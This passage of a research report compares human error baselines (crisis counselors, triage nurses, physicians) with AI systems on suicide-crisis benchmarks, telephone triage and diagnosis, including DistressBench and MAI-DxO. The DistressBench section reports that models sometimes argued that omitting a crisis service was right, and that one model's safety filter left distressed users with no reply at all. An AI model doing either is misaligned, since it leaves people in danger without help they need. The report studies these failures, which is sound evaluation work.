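Part of the gap may come from the counselors, because a counselor who never asks about suicide will find fewer people at risk. The centers' callers had similar characteristics and raised similar concerns, but counselors differed in how often they asked. Hoffberg and colleagues report that counselors asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls at centers in the national network and 52% of calls at other centers. The 77% is higher than the share of crisis callers whom counselors asked in 2003 and 2004, as one would expect if the new standards worked. But the two studies sampled different centers and kinds of calls, so the comparison is weak evidence of improvement.

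If their counselors were equally skilled, the center with 57% of callers at risk would record 19 times as many misses per call as the one with 3%. Anyone applying a baseline from one center to a chatbot with different users therefore first needs a description of that center's callers.

Centers also differ in how they respond to risk. Four centers that shared data on 42,242 calls from 2007 sent emergency services in 2.4% of them overall, but the rate was 0.5% at one center and 8.5% at another. Vibrant (2024), the nonprofit that runs the national line, still describes counselors' responses as variable and notes that studies disagree about how often counselors contact emergency services.

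### The 988 line today

The national network became the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline in July 2022. It has more than 200 independent centers and had routed about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats to them by September 2025, according to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The government mainly measures the line's capacity by the number of contacts, the share answered and the time taken to answer. These figures don't measure whether the person answering recognized an emergency.

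The best recent study of callers measured their opinions of the help they received. In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal adults who had called 12 centers in 2020 and 2021, shortly before the change to 988. Nearly 98% said the call had helped them, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves.

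This is good evidence that many callers value the service, but it can't show how often counselors miss suicide risk. Counselors chose whom to invite from the callers they had identified as suicidal, so callers whose risk they missed could not enter the study. They also did not invite anyone who needed emergency services. Hoffberg and colleagues found that many earlier studies also left out the callers at highest risk, and they judged 80% of the studies they reviewed to be at high risk of bias.

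A baseline should also state what training the counselors had, because "crisis counselor" covers both paid staff and volunteers. Of the 12 centers in the study by Gould and colleagues, four used only paid staff, one used only volunteers and seven used both. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers* (2025) requires counselors to pass training before they handle conversations alone, but sets no minimum number of hours and does not require a clinical license. Each center writes its own curriculum around the network's requirements, and 988 Lifeline has offered a shared online course since November 2022. One center, Lines for Life (2024), requires its volunteers to complete more than 30 hours of online study and attend classroom sessions.

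Training affects how well crisis counselors do. Hoffberg and colleagues call one randomized trial the strongest evidence on what happens during calls. Researchers monitored 1,507 calls to the national network while centers introduced a suicide intervention course at different times. Callers who spoke to a trained counselor had 1.74 times the odds of seeming less suicidal by the end of the call. A chatbot could therefore do better than the average counselor but worse than well-trained ones.

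### Why deaths are a poor yardstick

Counting deaths among users is a poor way to compare a chatbot with a crisis line, because suicide is rare even among people at high risk. *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide* reported 18 suicides among 3,962 cases in the six months after self-harm, or about one in 220. Crisis lines also seldom learn what happens to their callers, who do not have to give a name. Even when the outcome is known, a death doesn't prove that the counselor made an error, and a caller may survive despite terrible advice.

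Predicting who will die by suicide is a different task for a counselor or chatbot, and even experts do it badly. The usual measure is positive predictive value, the share of people rated high-risk who go on to die by suicide. *Risk Assessment Tools and Data-Driven Approaches for Predicting and Preventing Suicidal Behavior* cites a pooled value of 5.5% from 53 samples, over an average of 63 months. *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk* found values mostly between 1% and 13%. None of the 15 instruments it reviewed met its modest standard of identifying 80% of suicides while correctly ruling out 50% of everyone else.

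The four scales tested on the 3,962 cases did even worse, with predictive values below 1%. One flagged 16 of the 18 people who died, but only because it rated nearly everybody as moderate or high risk. Its predictive value was 0.5%, about the same as the share of all patients who died, so a moderate or high rating gave almost no information about who would die.

Low values are partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of people who will die by suicide, *s* the share of them whom a test flags, and *f* the share of everyone else whom it flags wrongly. Then

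positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

A test with *s* at 80% and *f* at 20% would be better than any of those scales. If one person in 200 will die, its predictive value is 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.199), or about 2%. The other 98% of the people it flagged would survive.

*Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* estimates that about half of suicides occur among patients whom clinicians or scales had rated as lower-risk, and finds no improvement over 40 years of research. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* reports that clinical judgment has the same weakness as the scales, and that official guidance in England, Australia and New Zealand now advises clinicians against using risk assessments to predict suicide.

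It is reasonable to expect a chatbot to notice when a user says he plans to kill himself tonight, to ask about suicide when the signs are ambiguous, and to help him reach someone who can keep him safe. A person listening to the call or reading the chat can check whether it did each of these things without knowing whether the user lived. Nobody should fault a chatbot for failing to predict a death that a psychiatrist could not have predicted either.

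*988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (Shastri, 2026) reports a study that found nearly 4,400 fewer suicide deaths among US teenagers and young adults than projected in the hotline's first two and a half years. If the projection was sound, the hotline may have saved many lives, but a change in a whole population's suicide rate doesn't show how often counselors make mistakes.

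Lawsuits over deaths that followed chatbot use describe individual failures in detail, and a transcript can show that a chatbot gave dangerous replies. But lawsuits don't show how often this happens. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many suicidal people used the same chatbot, and people it helped have no reason to sue. Comparing that rate with a crisis line's would require finding the line's failures just as thoroughly, which is difficult because crisis lines rarely keep a full written record that a family can find on a phone.

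OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This provides part of the missing denominator for calculating how often ChatGPT fails to respond well to suicide risk. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so the estimate would equal about 1.2 million people a week, and even a very low failure rate would affect many people.

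### Tests that include both people and AI

The most direct comparison comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models in Crisis Detection* (Deng, Rao and colleagues, 2025), which built a benchmark called PsyCrisisBench from 540 real calls to a hotline in Hangzhou, China. Half the calls were high-risk, and the other half were similar but not high-risk. Two trained hotline operators each read 270 transcripts and answered four yes-or-no questions about every caller, and 64 AI models did the same for all 540. The correct answers came from the hotline's standard assessment questionnaire.

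The scores are F1, the measure that combines precision and recall, here without weights for severity.

| Question | Two operators | Best of 64 models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the caller depressed? | 0.729 | 0.709 |
| Does the caller have suicidal thoughts? | 0.910 | 0.880 |
| Does the caller have a suicide plan? | 0.772 | 0.779 |
| Is the caller at high risk? | 0.897 | 0.907 |

The differences are small, and the confidence intervals overlap on all four questions. The comparison also favors the AI. Deng and colleagues picked the best model for each question after seeing the results, so the last column mixes several models that no hospital or hotline could buy as one product. The operators, who normally listen to callers, had to work from machine-made transcripts that contained errors and left out tone of voice. However, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

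As with NOHARM's composite score, these figures don't show how many high-risk callers each side missed. They also wouldn't hold on a real hotline, because they depend on the share of callers who are high-risk. Suppose an operator recognizes 90% of high-risk callers and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If half the callers are high-risk, 90% of the flags are correct, but if only 1% are high-risk, about 8% of the flags are correct. In the second case, a hotline that sent help to everyone flagged would soon overwhelm emergency services.

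PsyCrisisBench tests how well AI models read finished transcripts, whereas most of the errors that Mishara and colleagues recorded were in how operators conducted the conversation. A model reading a transcript benefits from every question the operator asked, but a chatbot on its own has to think of the questions, keep the person talking and decide what to do.

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore et al., 2025) reports that 16 therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, more often than the AI models did. But the test covered delusions, hallucinations, mania and obsessive thoughts as well as suicidal thoughts, so the remaining 7% is not a rate of missed suicide risk. Therapists also have more training than many crisis line volunteers, so their score is a suitable baseline for judging whether a chatbot can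 replace a therapist, but would be a demanding one for a chatbot covering a volunteer's shift.

A third comparison tests judgment about other people's replies. The revised Suicidal Ideation Response Inventory (SIRI-2) presents 24 remarks by suicidal clients, each with two possible replies, and test takers rate each reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score is the total distance from the ratings of a panel of suicide experts, so lower is better. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain et al., 2025) tested three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, better than mental health professionals had scored in earlier studies after training in suicide intervention. GPT-4o scored 45.7, close to counselors with master's degrees, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.5, close to untrained school staff.

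All three models rated the replies as more appropriate than the experts did. An AI that rates replies too generously could also accept weak replies of its own. The human scores came from other studies. Newer work has also shown that a model that can recognize a good reply may still not write one.

### Recognizing a crisis and acting on it

The most recent results come from *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026), which covers 25 models and 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' messages. For each conversation, they also listed 6 to 20 things a good reply should do, usually by rewriting an AI-drafted list, and weighted each item from 1 to 20. A panel of three AI models then judged which items each reply satisfied. In a sample of 75 conversations, the panel agreed with clinicians somewhat better than the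 clinicians agreed with one another.

The best model satisfied 88.4% of the weighted items and the median model 71.4%. Reference replies by clinicians scored 98.7%, but this isn't a human baseline, because the clinicians had the list of items in front of them while they wrote and most of them were editing an AI draft. Rein and colleagues say the figure shows only that a reply can satisfy the list. A counselor who answered without the list would surely score lower, but nobody knows by how much.

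The models mostly avoided saying anything harmful. The median model satisfied 94.5% of the items on harmless responses, but only 70.3% of those on directing the user to help and 46.0% of those on calming the situation. The pattern was similar in NOHARM, where omissions made up most of the severe errors.

The study's main finding is that models often recognized a crisis but did not do enough to direct the user to help. In 36,337 scored conversations, a model satisfied every item on recognizing the crisis. In 12,824 of these (35.3%), it missed at least one item on directing the user to help, such as naming a suitable crisis service. This rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

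A missed item may not be a severe error. The researchers examined 200 of these incomplete responses and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, though sometimes only earlier in the conversation, while 5.5% offered none. Multiplying 35.3% by 5.5% suggests that models offered no route to help in about 2% of the conversations where they fully recognized the crisis. This is a better estimate of severe error than 35.3%, although it leaves out replies that offered help too weak for the danger.

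It also leaves out conversations where the model did not fully recognize the crisis. Each of the 25 models answered each conversation three times, which gives 53,475 answers for the 713 conversations that had items for both recognition and help. The models fully recognized the crisis in 36,337 of these answers (68%) and missed at least one recognition item in the other 32%. Some of these misses are probably trivial, because clinicians disagreed about whether a reply must name the user's distress or can show understanding in other ways.

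Models scored about the same when users were planning harm (70.0%) as when they were acting on it (71.9%). One commercial model returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. It returned nothing in 34.2% of conversations in which distress was escalating, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

The omissions do not seem to come from a lack of ability. For items a model had missed, the researchers showed it its own reply and one that satisfied the item. The model could nearly always pick the reply that satisfied the item when told what the item was. Without being told, it usually picked its own reply as the better message. The models' answers sometimes included arguments that leaving out the crisis service was right. Developers could presumably train the models to do otherwise, since one model already calms users far better than the median model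 does.

DistressBench has weaknesses as a measure of care. Longer replies score higher, partly because they have more chances to satisfy an item, and adjusting for length moves the top model from first place to seventh. That model's median reply is 747 words long, which someone in acute distress may not read. Most of the conversations have three user messages or fewer, and the users' messages are fixed in advance. In a separate set of 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, testers tried to make one model fail and succeeded in 18. This is weak evidence about ordinary users, but it suggests that short tests can miss failures that develop slowly.

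Developers' own tests use similar conversations. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Because OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, the failure rates of 9% and 23% can't be multiplied by the 1.2 million people a week to estimate how many users get a bad answer. OpenAI gave no score for counselors on the same conversations.

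Human counselors also recognize danger without acting on it. Joiner and colleagues report that in the calls from 2003 and 2004, counselors knew in 159 cases that the caller was considering suicide and by what means, but asked only 30 of those callers whether an attempt was already in progress. Comparing this 81% omission rate with the models' 35.3% does not show that the AI is safer, because the tasks and scoring differed. The counselors were under pressure, talking to real people, and the monitors checked whether they asked one particular question. The models were answering written messages and had to satisfy a longer list of criteria.

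### The baseline a crisis chatbot can have now

The two operators in PsyCrisisBench provide a usable but limited baseline for software that reads transcripts and flags callers at risk. The evaluator should ask for their misses and false alarms separately and recalculate the results for the hotline's real mix of callers.

There is no adequate human baseline yet for a chatbot that talks to suicidal people. The closest is the set of 33 attempts in progress, but using it as the bar for deployment would be a mistake, because a chatbot could match those counselors and still make no effort to help three in ten people who were in the middle of an attempt. The figure shows that human counselors sometimes fail, but it is too old and too uncertain to justify replacing them.

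Researchers could start collecting a better baseline without much difficulty. Rein and colleagues are releasing 359 of their conversations, and counselors now working at the 988 Lifeline could answer them at live-chat speed without seeing the lists. Judges could then score the counselors' and the AI's replies without knowing which were which. If counselors failed to offer any route to help about 2% of the time, answering all 359 conversations once would produce only about seven such failures, so the study would need many counselors.

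Written replies would still not show whether a counselor or chatbot asks about suicide when the user hasn't mentioned it. Testing that requires live conversations, either with actors or under supervision on a real service. The 988 network could supply some of the human data, since it already requires centers to take part in monitoring conversations and to review the records when they learn of a serious event afterwards. If it published how many monitored callers were in immediate danger, and how many of those the counselor failed to recognize or help, a chatbot's developer could calculate a current human error rate.

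## How often nurses and physicians make severe errors, and how AI compares

Researchers have measured the errors of nurses and physicians far more often than those of crisis counselors, but the results are hard to use. Published rates of under-triage on the telephone range from about 1 in 3,000 calls to 9 in 10. Most of the variation comes from how the researchers looked for errors and which patients they counted, so an evaluator who uses one of these rates as a human baseline needs to know both.

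### Nurses and physicians answering the same kinds of calls

A large Danish comparison suggests that physicians are not a stricter baseline than nurses for judging AI in telephone triage, despite their additional training. *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) examined recorded calls to two out-of-hours services. In one region, general practitioners (GPs) answered the phone without decision software. In and around Copenhagen, nurses shared the work with physicians from various specialties, including surgery and anesthesiology. The nurses had to use decision software, while it was optional for the Copenhagen physicians.

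Twenty-four physicians who also did telephone triage assessed 1,294 randomly chosen calls, one physician per call. Beeps hid anything that revealed the call-taker's profession. The physicians rated each decision on a seven-point scale from severe under-triage to severe over-triage, and the researchers called the two worst grades at each end "clinically relevant".

| | Nurses | GPs | Other physicians |
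|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically relevant under-triage | 3.7% | 7.3% | 6.1% |
| Any under-triage, including mild | 10.3% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Clinically relevant over-triage | 9.1% | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| Average length of call | 4 min 44 s | 2 min 57 s | 4 min 1 s |

The nurses under-triaged half as often as the GPs and over-triaged about twice as often. An AI system that under-triaged 5% of these calls would do better than both groups of physicians but worse than the nurses. An evaluator who chose GPs because they seemed like the stricter baseline would be setting a lower bar for safety, though a higher one for avoiding unnecessary visits. Adding the two error rates together would hide the nurses' advantage on under-triage, because the GPs had the lowest total (11.6%, against 12.8% for nurses and 14.3% for the other physicians).

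The nurses' caution explains part of their result, but they also seem to have gathered information better than the physicians. The assessors judged that nurses identified the caller's problem poorly in 19.9% of calls, compared with 30.3% for GPs and 34.1% for the other physicians.

The comparison doesn't prove that nurses are better at triage than physicians, because the nurses had the software and could pass difficult calls to a physician. A fair name for the baseline would be "a nurse with decision software and a physician to turn to". The GPs were also paid per service and the Copenhagen staff by the hour, which may help explain the GPs' short calls. The estimate is imprecise because nurses and GPs together had only 44 clinically relevant under-triaged calls. The confidence interval for the nurses' risk runs from 28% to 93% of the GPs' risk.

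All the assessors were physicians, and they tended to rate people from their own professional background more favorably, which put the nurses at a disadvantage. When the researchers adjusted for this bias, the nurses' lead generally grew.

A follow-up, *Factors associated with undertriage and overtriage in telephone triage in Danish out-of-hours* (2023), examined 405 calls about patients aged 30 or over with abdominal pain. These calls were riskier, because such pain can come from a heart attack or a torn aorta as well as from something trivial. Assessors judged that clinically relevant under-triage occurred in 32 calls (7.9%). Nurses again had about half the GPs' risk of under-triage and about four times their risk of over-triage. Under-triage varied about as much by time of day as by profession, occurring in 13.2% of night calls and 6.4% of the others. A daytime human baseline could therefore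 be too demanding for a system that will work at night.

In another study, by Sexton and colleagues, clinicians on England's NHS 111 phone line missed emergencies more often than operators without clinical training. The operators ask callers questions from a script, and about half the callers then speak to a clinician. The clinicians judged that 16.4% of very urgent cases could wait, while the operators had made the same mistake in only 5.3% of them (159 of 3,003).

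The operators achieved this by rating many more callers as needing care within two hours. Only 20.8% of those callers went to an emergency department in the next day, against 46.0% of those whom clinicians rated that way. The operators also look better in these data than they should, because the data cover only calls that operators passed on as urgent. Callers whom an operator had wrongly told to look after themselves at home would mostly be missing. Still, for an AI system that would answer the phone first, the operators' record is a more relevant baseline than the clinicians'.

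None of these figures is a rate of severe errors. In the Danish studies, "clinically relevant" under-triage includes both calls that risked severe consequences and calls where such consequences were unlikely. The researchers combined the two groups because assessors had disagreed too much when using the full scale. The rate of severe errors must be lower than 3.7% for the nurses and 7.3% for the GPs, but any exact figure would depend on grades that assessors could not apply consistently.

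### How the method changes the rate

Researchers can find triage errors by searching records as well as by listening to calls. *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description and interpersonal* (Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod, 2017) searched the records of the same Copenhagen helpline. It counted a call only if the helpline had not arranged for anyone to see the patient, someone then phoned for an ambulance within two hours, and a hospital admitted the patient.

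*Factors associated with undertriage in patients classified by the need to visit* (Inokuchi, Jin and colleagues, 2021) used the records of a private service in Tokyo whose nurses send doctors to patients' homes, so doctors checked the nurses' decisions in person. A case counted as under-triage if the nurse judged that the patient needed to be seen within one or six hours but the visiting doctor decided that the patient needed an ambulance.

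Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008), in *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling at Dutch out of hours*, had standardized patients, people trained to present a scripted case, make 357 calls to 17 centers. None of the centers noticed that the calls were tests. Most of the cases came in pairs that differed in one fact, which the caller revealed only if asked. In one pair, a parent reported that a five-year-old had vomited and asked about giving him paracetamol. In the urgent version, the boy had hit his head that afternoon.

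The table compares these results with those of the systematic review that Nguyen and colleagues cite. That review reports the share of contacts that were safe, so its figures in the table are 100% minus that share.

| Source | Who made the decision | How researchers found errors | Counted out of | Under-triaged or unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamst-Jensen and colleagues | Nurses and physicians, Copenhagen | Ambulance call and hospital admission soon afterwards | 937,056 calls | 0.035% |
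| Inokuchi and colleagues | Nurses, Tokyo | Doctor's home visit | 19,759 patients visited | 1.3% |
| | | | 10,742 of them, leaving out those who needed only over-the-counter medicine | 2.4% |
| Sexton and colleagues | Clinicians, typically nurses, England | Hospital records for the next 24 hours | 98,946 calls | 1.7% |
| | | | 3,003 patients whom emergency departments found very urgent | 16.4% |
| | | | 7,931 patients admitted to hospital | 18.6% |
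| Review cited by Nguyen and colleagues | Various | 13 studies of real patients | All contacts | 3% |
| | | | High-urgency contacts | 11% |
| | | 10 studies of simulated patients | High-risk test cases | 54% |
| Graversen and colleagues | Nurses, Denmark | Physicians listened to recordings | 430 calls | 3.7% |
| | GPs, Denmark | | 423 calls | 7.3% |
| | Other physicians, Denmark | | 441 calls | 6.1% |
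| Derkx and colleagues | Call handlers described as non-clinicians, Netherlands | Unannounced standardized patients | 357 test calls | 41% |
| | | | 153 test calls that needed a visit the same evening | 89% |

The two Copenhagen results show how much the measured rate of under-triage depends on the method. At the same helpline, two years apart, physicians who listened to recordings found under-triage at least a hundred times as often as the search of records did. The search missed patients who waited three hours before calling an ambulance, whose own doctor arranged the admission, or who died at home. The physicians also counted bad decisions that did no harm.

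The search of the records didn't give a precise count of severe errors either. It found 327 patients, and Gamst-Jensen and colleagues listened to the calls of 19 of them. A nurse or physician had told one elderly woman with severe abdominal pain to take two paracetamol and rest, because it was "probably just a stomach infection". She later called for an ambulance, and the emergency service treated the problem as chest pain. But another of the 19 was a man who had inhaled smoke, and the hospital admitted him for social reasons.

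The 41% under-triage rate from the Netherlands depends heavily on the mix of cases. Three of the seven cases needed a visit the same evening, and advice to stay at home was correct for the other four. Only the three urgent cases could be under-triaged, so the highest possible rate was 43%. The handlers advised a visit in only 17 of the 153 calls about those cases. If only one of the seven cases had been urgent, the same handlers would have had a rate of about 13%.

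The handlers did so badly mainly because they asked too few questions, on average only 21% of those that a panel of GPs considered essential. Advice was sometimes poor even when the patient had given the key information. Six times, a GP called back a patient with fever who had mentioned taking a malaria drug, and in four of those calls the GP advised the patient to stay at home. An editorial, *Telephone triage in out of hours call centres*, remarked that GPs did little better than the less trained handlers, although six calls are too few to estimate the difference.

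The Dutch cases were unusually hard in one respect, because real callers often volunteer the important fact. A parent worried about a head injury will probably mention it. The cases were also less dangerous than some real calls, because the researchers left out those that needed immediate care. Derkx and colleagues note that call handlers respond much more accurately to very urgent cases. The 89% is therefore good evidence that handlers miss dangerous facts they have to ask for, but a poor estimate of how often they miss a stroke or a heart attack.

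The 1.3% figure from Tokyo may leave out the most worrying errors. Doctors visited patients whom the nurses had judged to need care within hours, but not those told to stay at home. If a nurse dismissed a heart attack as indigestion, that error would not be counted.

Routine hospital records, such as England's, give the most useful baseline for missed emergencies because they cover thousands of real calls and let researchers calculate the share of emergencies that clinicians miss. But that share includes reasonable decisions as well as serious errors. Hospitals admitted about half of the 493 callers with very urgent conditions that clinicians had judged less urgent. Of the 1,477 callers admitted after a clinician had said they could wait, 63% went home within a day.

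The 253 clinicians in the English study also varied widely around the average. After adjusting for the type of patient and call, Sexton and colleagues estimated that the odds of under-triage leading to an admission were about 16 times as high for a clinician near the bad end of the range as for one near the good end.

Averaging the rates in the table into a single figure for "nurses" would be a mistake. Haimi and Wheeler (2024) criticize research on telephone triage for using poorly defined terms and grouping together decision makers with very different training. A better baseline is the study whose callers and method most resemble the planned test of the AI, and the best option is to test nurses on the same cases as the AI.

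### AI and triage nurses

Few studies have done that. A review by Nguyen and colleagues cites one from a hospital emergency department, where patients used a digital triage tool and nurses assessed them with the Manchester Triage System, a standard method for sorting patients by urgency. The tool recognized more urgent cases than the nurses did, but it also over-triaged more patients. Some of the review's authors worked for companies that make digital triage or consultation tools, and the study predates today's language models.

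Most of the newer evidence does not include nurses. For example, ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate of 51.6% is lower than the 89% from the Netherlands and higher than the 16.4% from England. These rates are hard to compare because no nurse took ChatGPT Health's test, and the Dutch handlers had to ask for information that ChatGPT Health was given in a written case.

The Danish results suggest that a useful comparison would report under-triage and over-triage for both the AI and the nurses. If the AI is better on one and worse on the other, the next step is to see how many emergencies it would miss if its developer adjusted it to over-triage as often as the nurses do.

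### How often physicians miss dangerous diseases

For diagnosis, the best-known estimates of severe error are national totals. They are much less certain than they sound.

AHRQ published a systematic review, *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department*, in December 2022. It estimated that US emergency departments misdiagnose 5.7% of patients, that 2.0% suffer some harm as a result, and that about 0.3% die or suffer permanent disability. At 130 million visits a year, that comes to 7.4 million errors and about 370,000 cases of serious harm, including 250,000 deaths.

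The overall rates came from three studies in Canada, Spain and Switzerland, with 1,758 patients in total. The estimate of deaths came from the Canadian study, in which one of 503 patients died after a diagnostic error. One in 503 is 0.2%, and 0.2% of 130 million is about 260,000. But a single death is very weak evidence for a rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.005% to 1.1%, or from about 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year. The Canadian patients had also been in the parts of the department that treat the sickest people, so their risk was probably higher than the average American visitor's.

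The American College of Emergency Physicians and other professional groups objected to the extrapolation from one death and to the use of foreign hospitals, where emergency doctors may have different training. They also objected to the definition of an error. An emergency physician's job is to find out whether a patient is in danger and start the right care. The final diagnosis often comes later, on a ward. If an emergency physician admits someone with unexplained chest pain and doctors on the ward find a blood clot in the lung, a researcher who compares the two diagnoses may record an error even though the patient got the right care.

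The objection to the death toll is convincing, but it doesn't show that severe errors are rare, because a rate based on one death could be too low as well as too high. An evaluator can reasonably treat 0.3% as a rough guide to the size of the problem, but shouldn't reject an AI system for a rate of 0.4% or accept one for a rate of 0.2%.

David Newman-Toker, who led the AHRQ review, and his colleagues used a different method in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (2023), which covers all kinds of care. They started with the number of new cases of dangerous vascular diseases, infections and cancers each year, about 13.7 million. Using earlier research, they estimated that clinicians miss or diagnose late an average of 11.1% of these cases, and that the error leads to death or permanent disability in an average of 4.4% of all the cases, or about 600,000 a year. Allowing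 for all other diseases raised the total to 795,000, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000.

The error rates for single diseases are more useful as human baselines than the national total because they count errors per patient with the disease. Clinicians missed about 1.5% of heart attacks, 17.5% of strokes and 62% of spinal abscesses, which are pockets of infection that can cause paralysis. An AI system that missed 5% of each would be worse than clinicians at recognizing heart attacks and far better at recognizing the other two. But these rates come from studies with different methods and definitions, so they have the same weakness as the triage rates. The agreement between the 2023 estimate and the AHRQ review is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same group led both and used some of the same research.

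Many of the underlying studies rely on clinicians who read old records and decide whether a colleague made an error. These reviewers usually know what happened to the patient, and people tend to judge a decision more harshly after it has turned out badly, which is called hindsight bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney demonstrated this in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991) by giving 112 anesthesiologists case descriptions that were identical except for whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was permanent.

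Reviewers also disagree with one another, as PSNet notes, and this matters most when errors are rare. Suppose 3 visits in 1,000 involve a severe error. A reviewer who recognizes all three, but wrongly identifies one in 1% of the other visits, will report about 13. Requiring two reviewers to agree removes many of the false findings, but also some real errors that only one of them recognizes.

When clinicians' error rates come from old records, hindsight and false findings of error raise them, while unrecorded errors lower them. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and it probably varies between studies. Neither problem arises in the same form when an AI system answers a case with a fixed reference standard before anyone knows the outcome. A rate from old records is therefore a poor match for a rate from an AI test, even when both are meant to count severe errors.

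### MAI-DxO against generalist physicians

The most prominent recent comparison avoids that mismatch by giving physicians and AI the same cases. It tested Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents that, like a panel of doctors, question the patient, order tests and debate possible diagnoses. The company published the results in *Science* in October 2026 and announced them in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

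The AI and the physicians diagnosed simulated patients. They could ask for more information, order tests and revise their diagnoses as results came in. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the share of cases in which each reached the expected diagnosis.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
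| 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

Textbooks and online references helped the physicians considerably. MAI-DxO was right nearly four times as often as physicians without them, and still 2.3 times as often as physicians with them. The new study therefore answers one of the main objections to Microsoft's earlier test, in which physicians had no references and the system scored up to 85%, according to *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025).

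The physicians in Microsoft's comparison were generalists, but very hard cases normally go to specialists or a team from several specialties. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes this omission in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). It also reports that much of the system's improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that Microsoft's way of coordinating them added to the gain. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. If stronger models account for much of the improvement, the system's lead over physicians probably isn't limited to one company's product, and it may already be larger with newer models.

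The lead doesn't seem to come from ordering every possible test either. A version that Microsoft designed to limit costs still scored 81% on the very hard cases.

The emergency cases are the better guide to everyday care because they come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of real emergency visits. Physicians were wrong 53% of the time on these cases, whereas the AHRQ review put the error rate in real emergency departments at 5.7%. Differences in method surely explain much of this ninefold gap. The simulation asked physicians to name a particular diagnosis without seeing a patient or consulting a colleague, while the studies behind the 5.7% counted failures during ordinary care.

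MAI-DxO made fewer than half as many errors as physicians on the same cases. Comparing its 20% error rate with the 5.7% rate for physicians would instead make it look more than three times as error-prone. The physicians' scores in the study are useful because they allow a comparison on the same cases, even though they are a poor measure of how often physicians are wrong at work.

### Why diagnostic accuracy does not give a severe-error rate

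MAI-DxO's results are strong evidence that it diagnoses better than generalists working alone, but they don't show how often either would miss a life-threatening condition. A diagnostic score counts every wrong answer equally, whether the system confuses two harmless rashes or mistakes a torn aorta for heartburn.

Let *p* be the share of patients who have a given condition, *m* the share of those patients whose condition goes unrecognized, and *h* the chance that failing to recognize it could lead to death or lasting serious harm. Adding up over all conditions,

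diagnostic error rate = sum of *p* × *m*

severe diagnostic error rate = sum of *p* × *m* × *h*

Newman-Toker and colleagues used the second kind of calculation. Accuracy scores come from the first kind, so they leave out *h*, which is close to zero for most complaints people bring to an emergency department.

Suppose 1,000 people visit an emergency department and 50 of them have a condition that could kill them. Suppose also that the AI and the physicians reach the right diagnosis as often as they did in Microsoft's emergency cases. The breakdown of their errors is invented.

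| | Right diagnosis | Wrong, harmless condition | Wrong, dangerous condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 800 | 180 | 20 |
| Physicians | 470 | 525 | 5 |

The AI makes fewer than half as many errors as physicians, but the published scores are consistent with it missing four times as many dangerous conditions. This could happen if physicians concentrated on ruling out the worst possibilities and cared little about naming a minor illness exactly, which is how emergency doctors describe their work. The scores fit equally well with the AI missing 2 dangerous conditions and the physicians missing 20. That seems more likely, because a system that knows more medicine should usually recognize more dangerous diseases too. But the scores can't establish which pattern is correct, and 62% fewer errors overall doesn't imply 62% fewer severe errors.

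A wrong diagnosis can also lead to safe care. A physician who suspects a heart attack when the patient has a clot in the lung will keep the patient in the hospital, where further tests are likely to reveal the mistake. Care can be dangerous even when the diagnosis is right, as when ChatGPT Health recognized diabetic ketoacidosis but recommended an outpatient visit. Even a perfect diagnostic score would not rule out such errors. Treatment plans are a more direct measure of safety, but NOHARM reports only a composite score for physicians.

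Microsoft could use its existing cases to approximate a severe-error rate. Emergency physicians who hadn't seen the results could mark the cases in which a missed diagnosis might lead to death or lasting harm. The researchers could then report how often the AI and the physicians missed those diagnoses, and whether the next step each proposed would have kept the patient safe anyway.

In the company's planned study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, real patients will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians evaluate them independently. The study could show whether MAI-DxO keeps its lead when patients forget things, describe their symptoms badly or leave out the important fact, as the Dutch callers did. But it will include few severe errors. If physicians seriously harm about 0.3% of emergency patients through diagnostic error, as AHRQ estimated, a study of 1,000 patients would include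 about three such cases.

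## Testing AI and clinicians on the same terms

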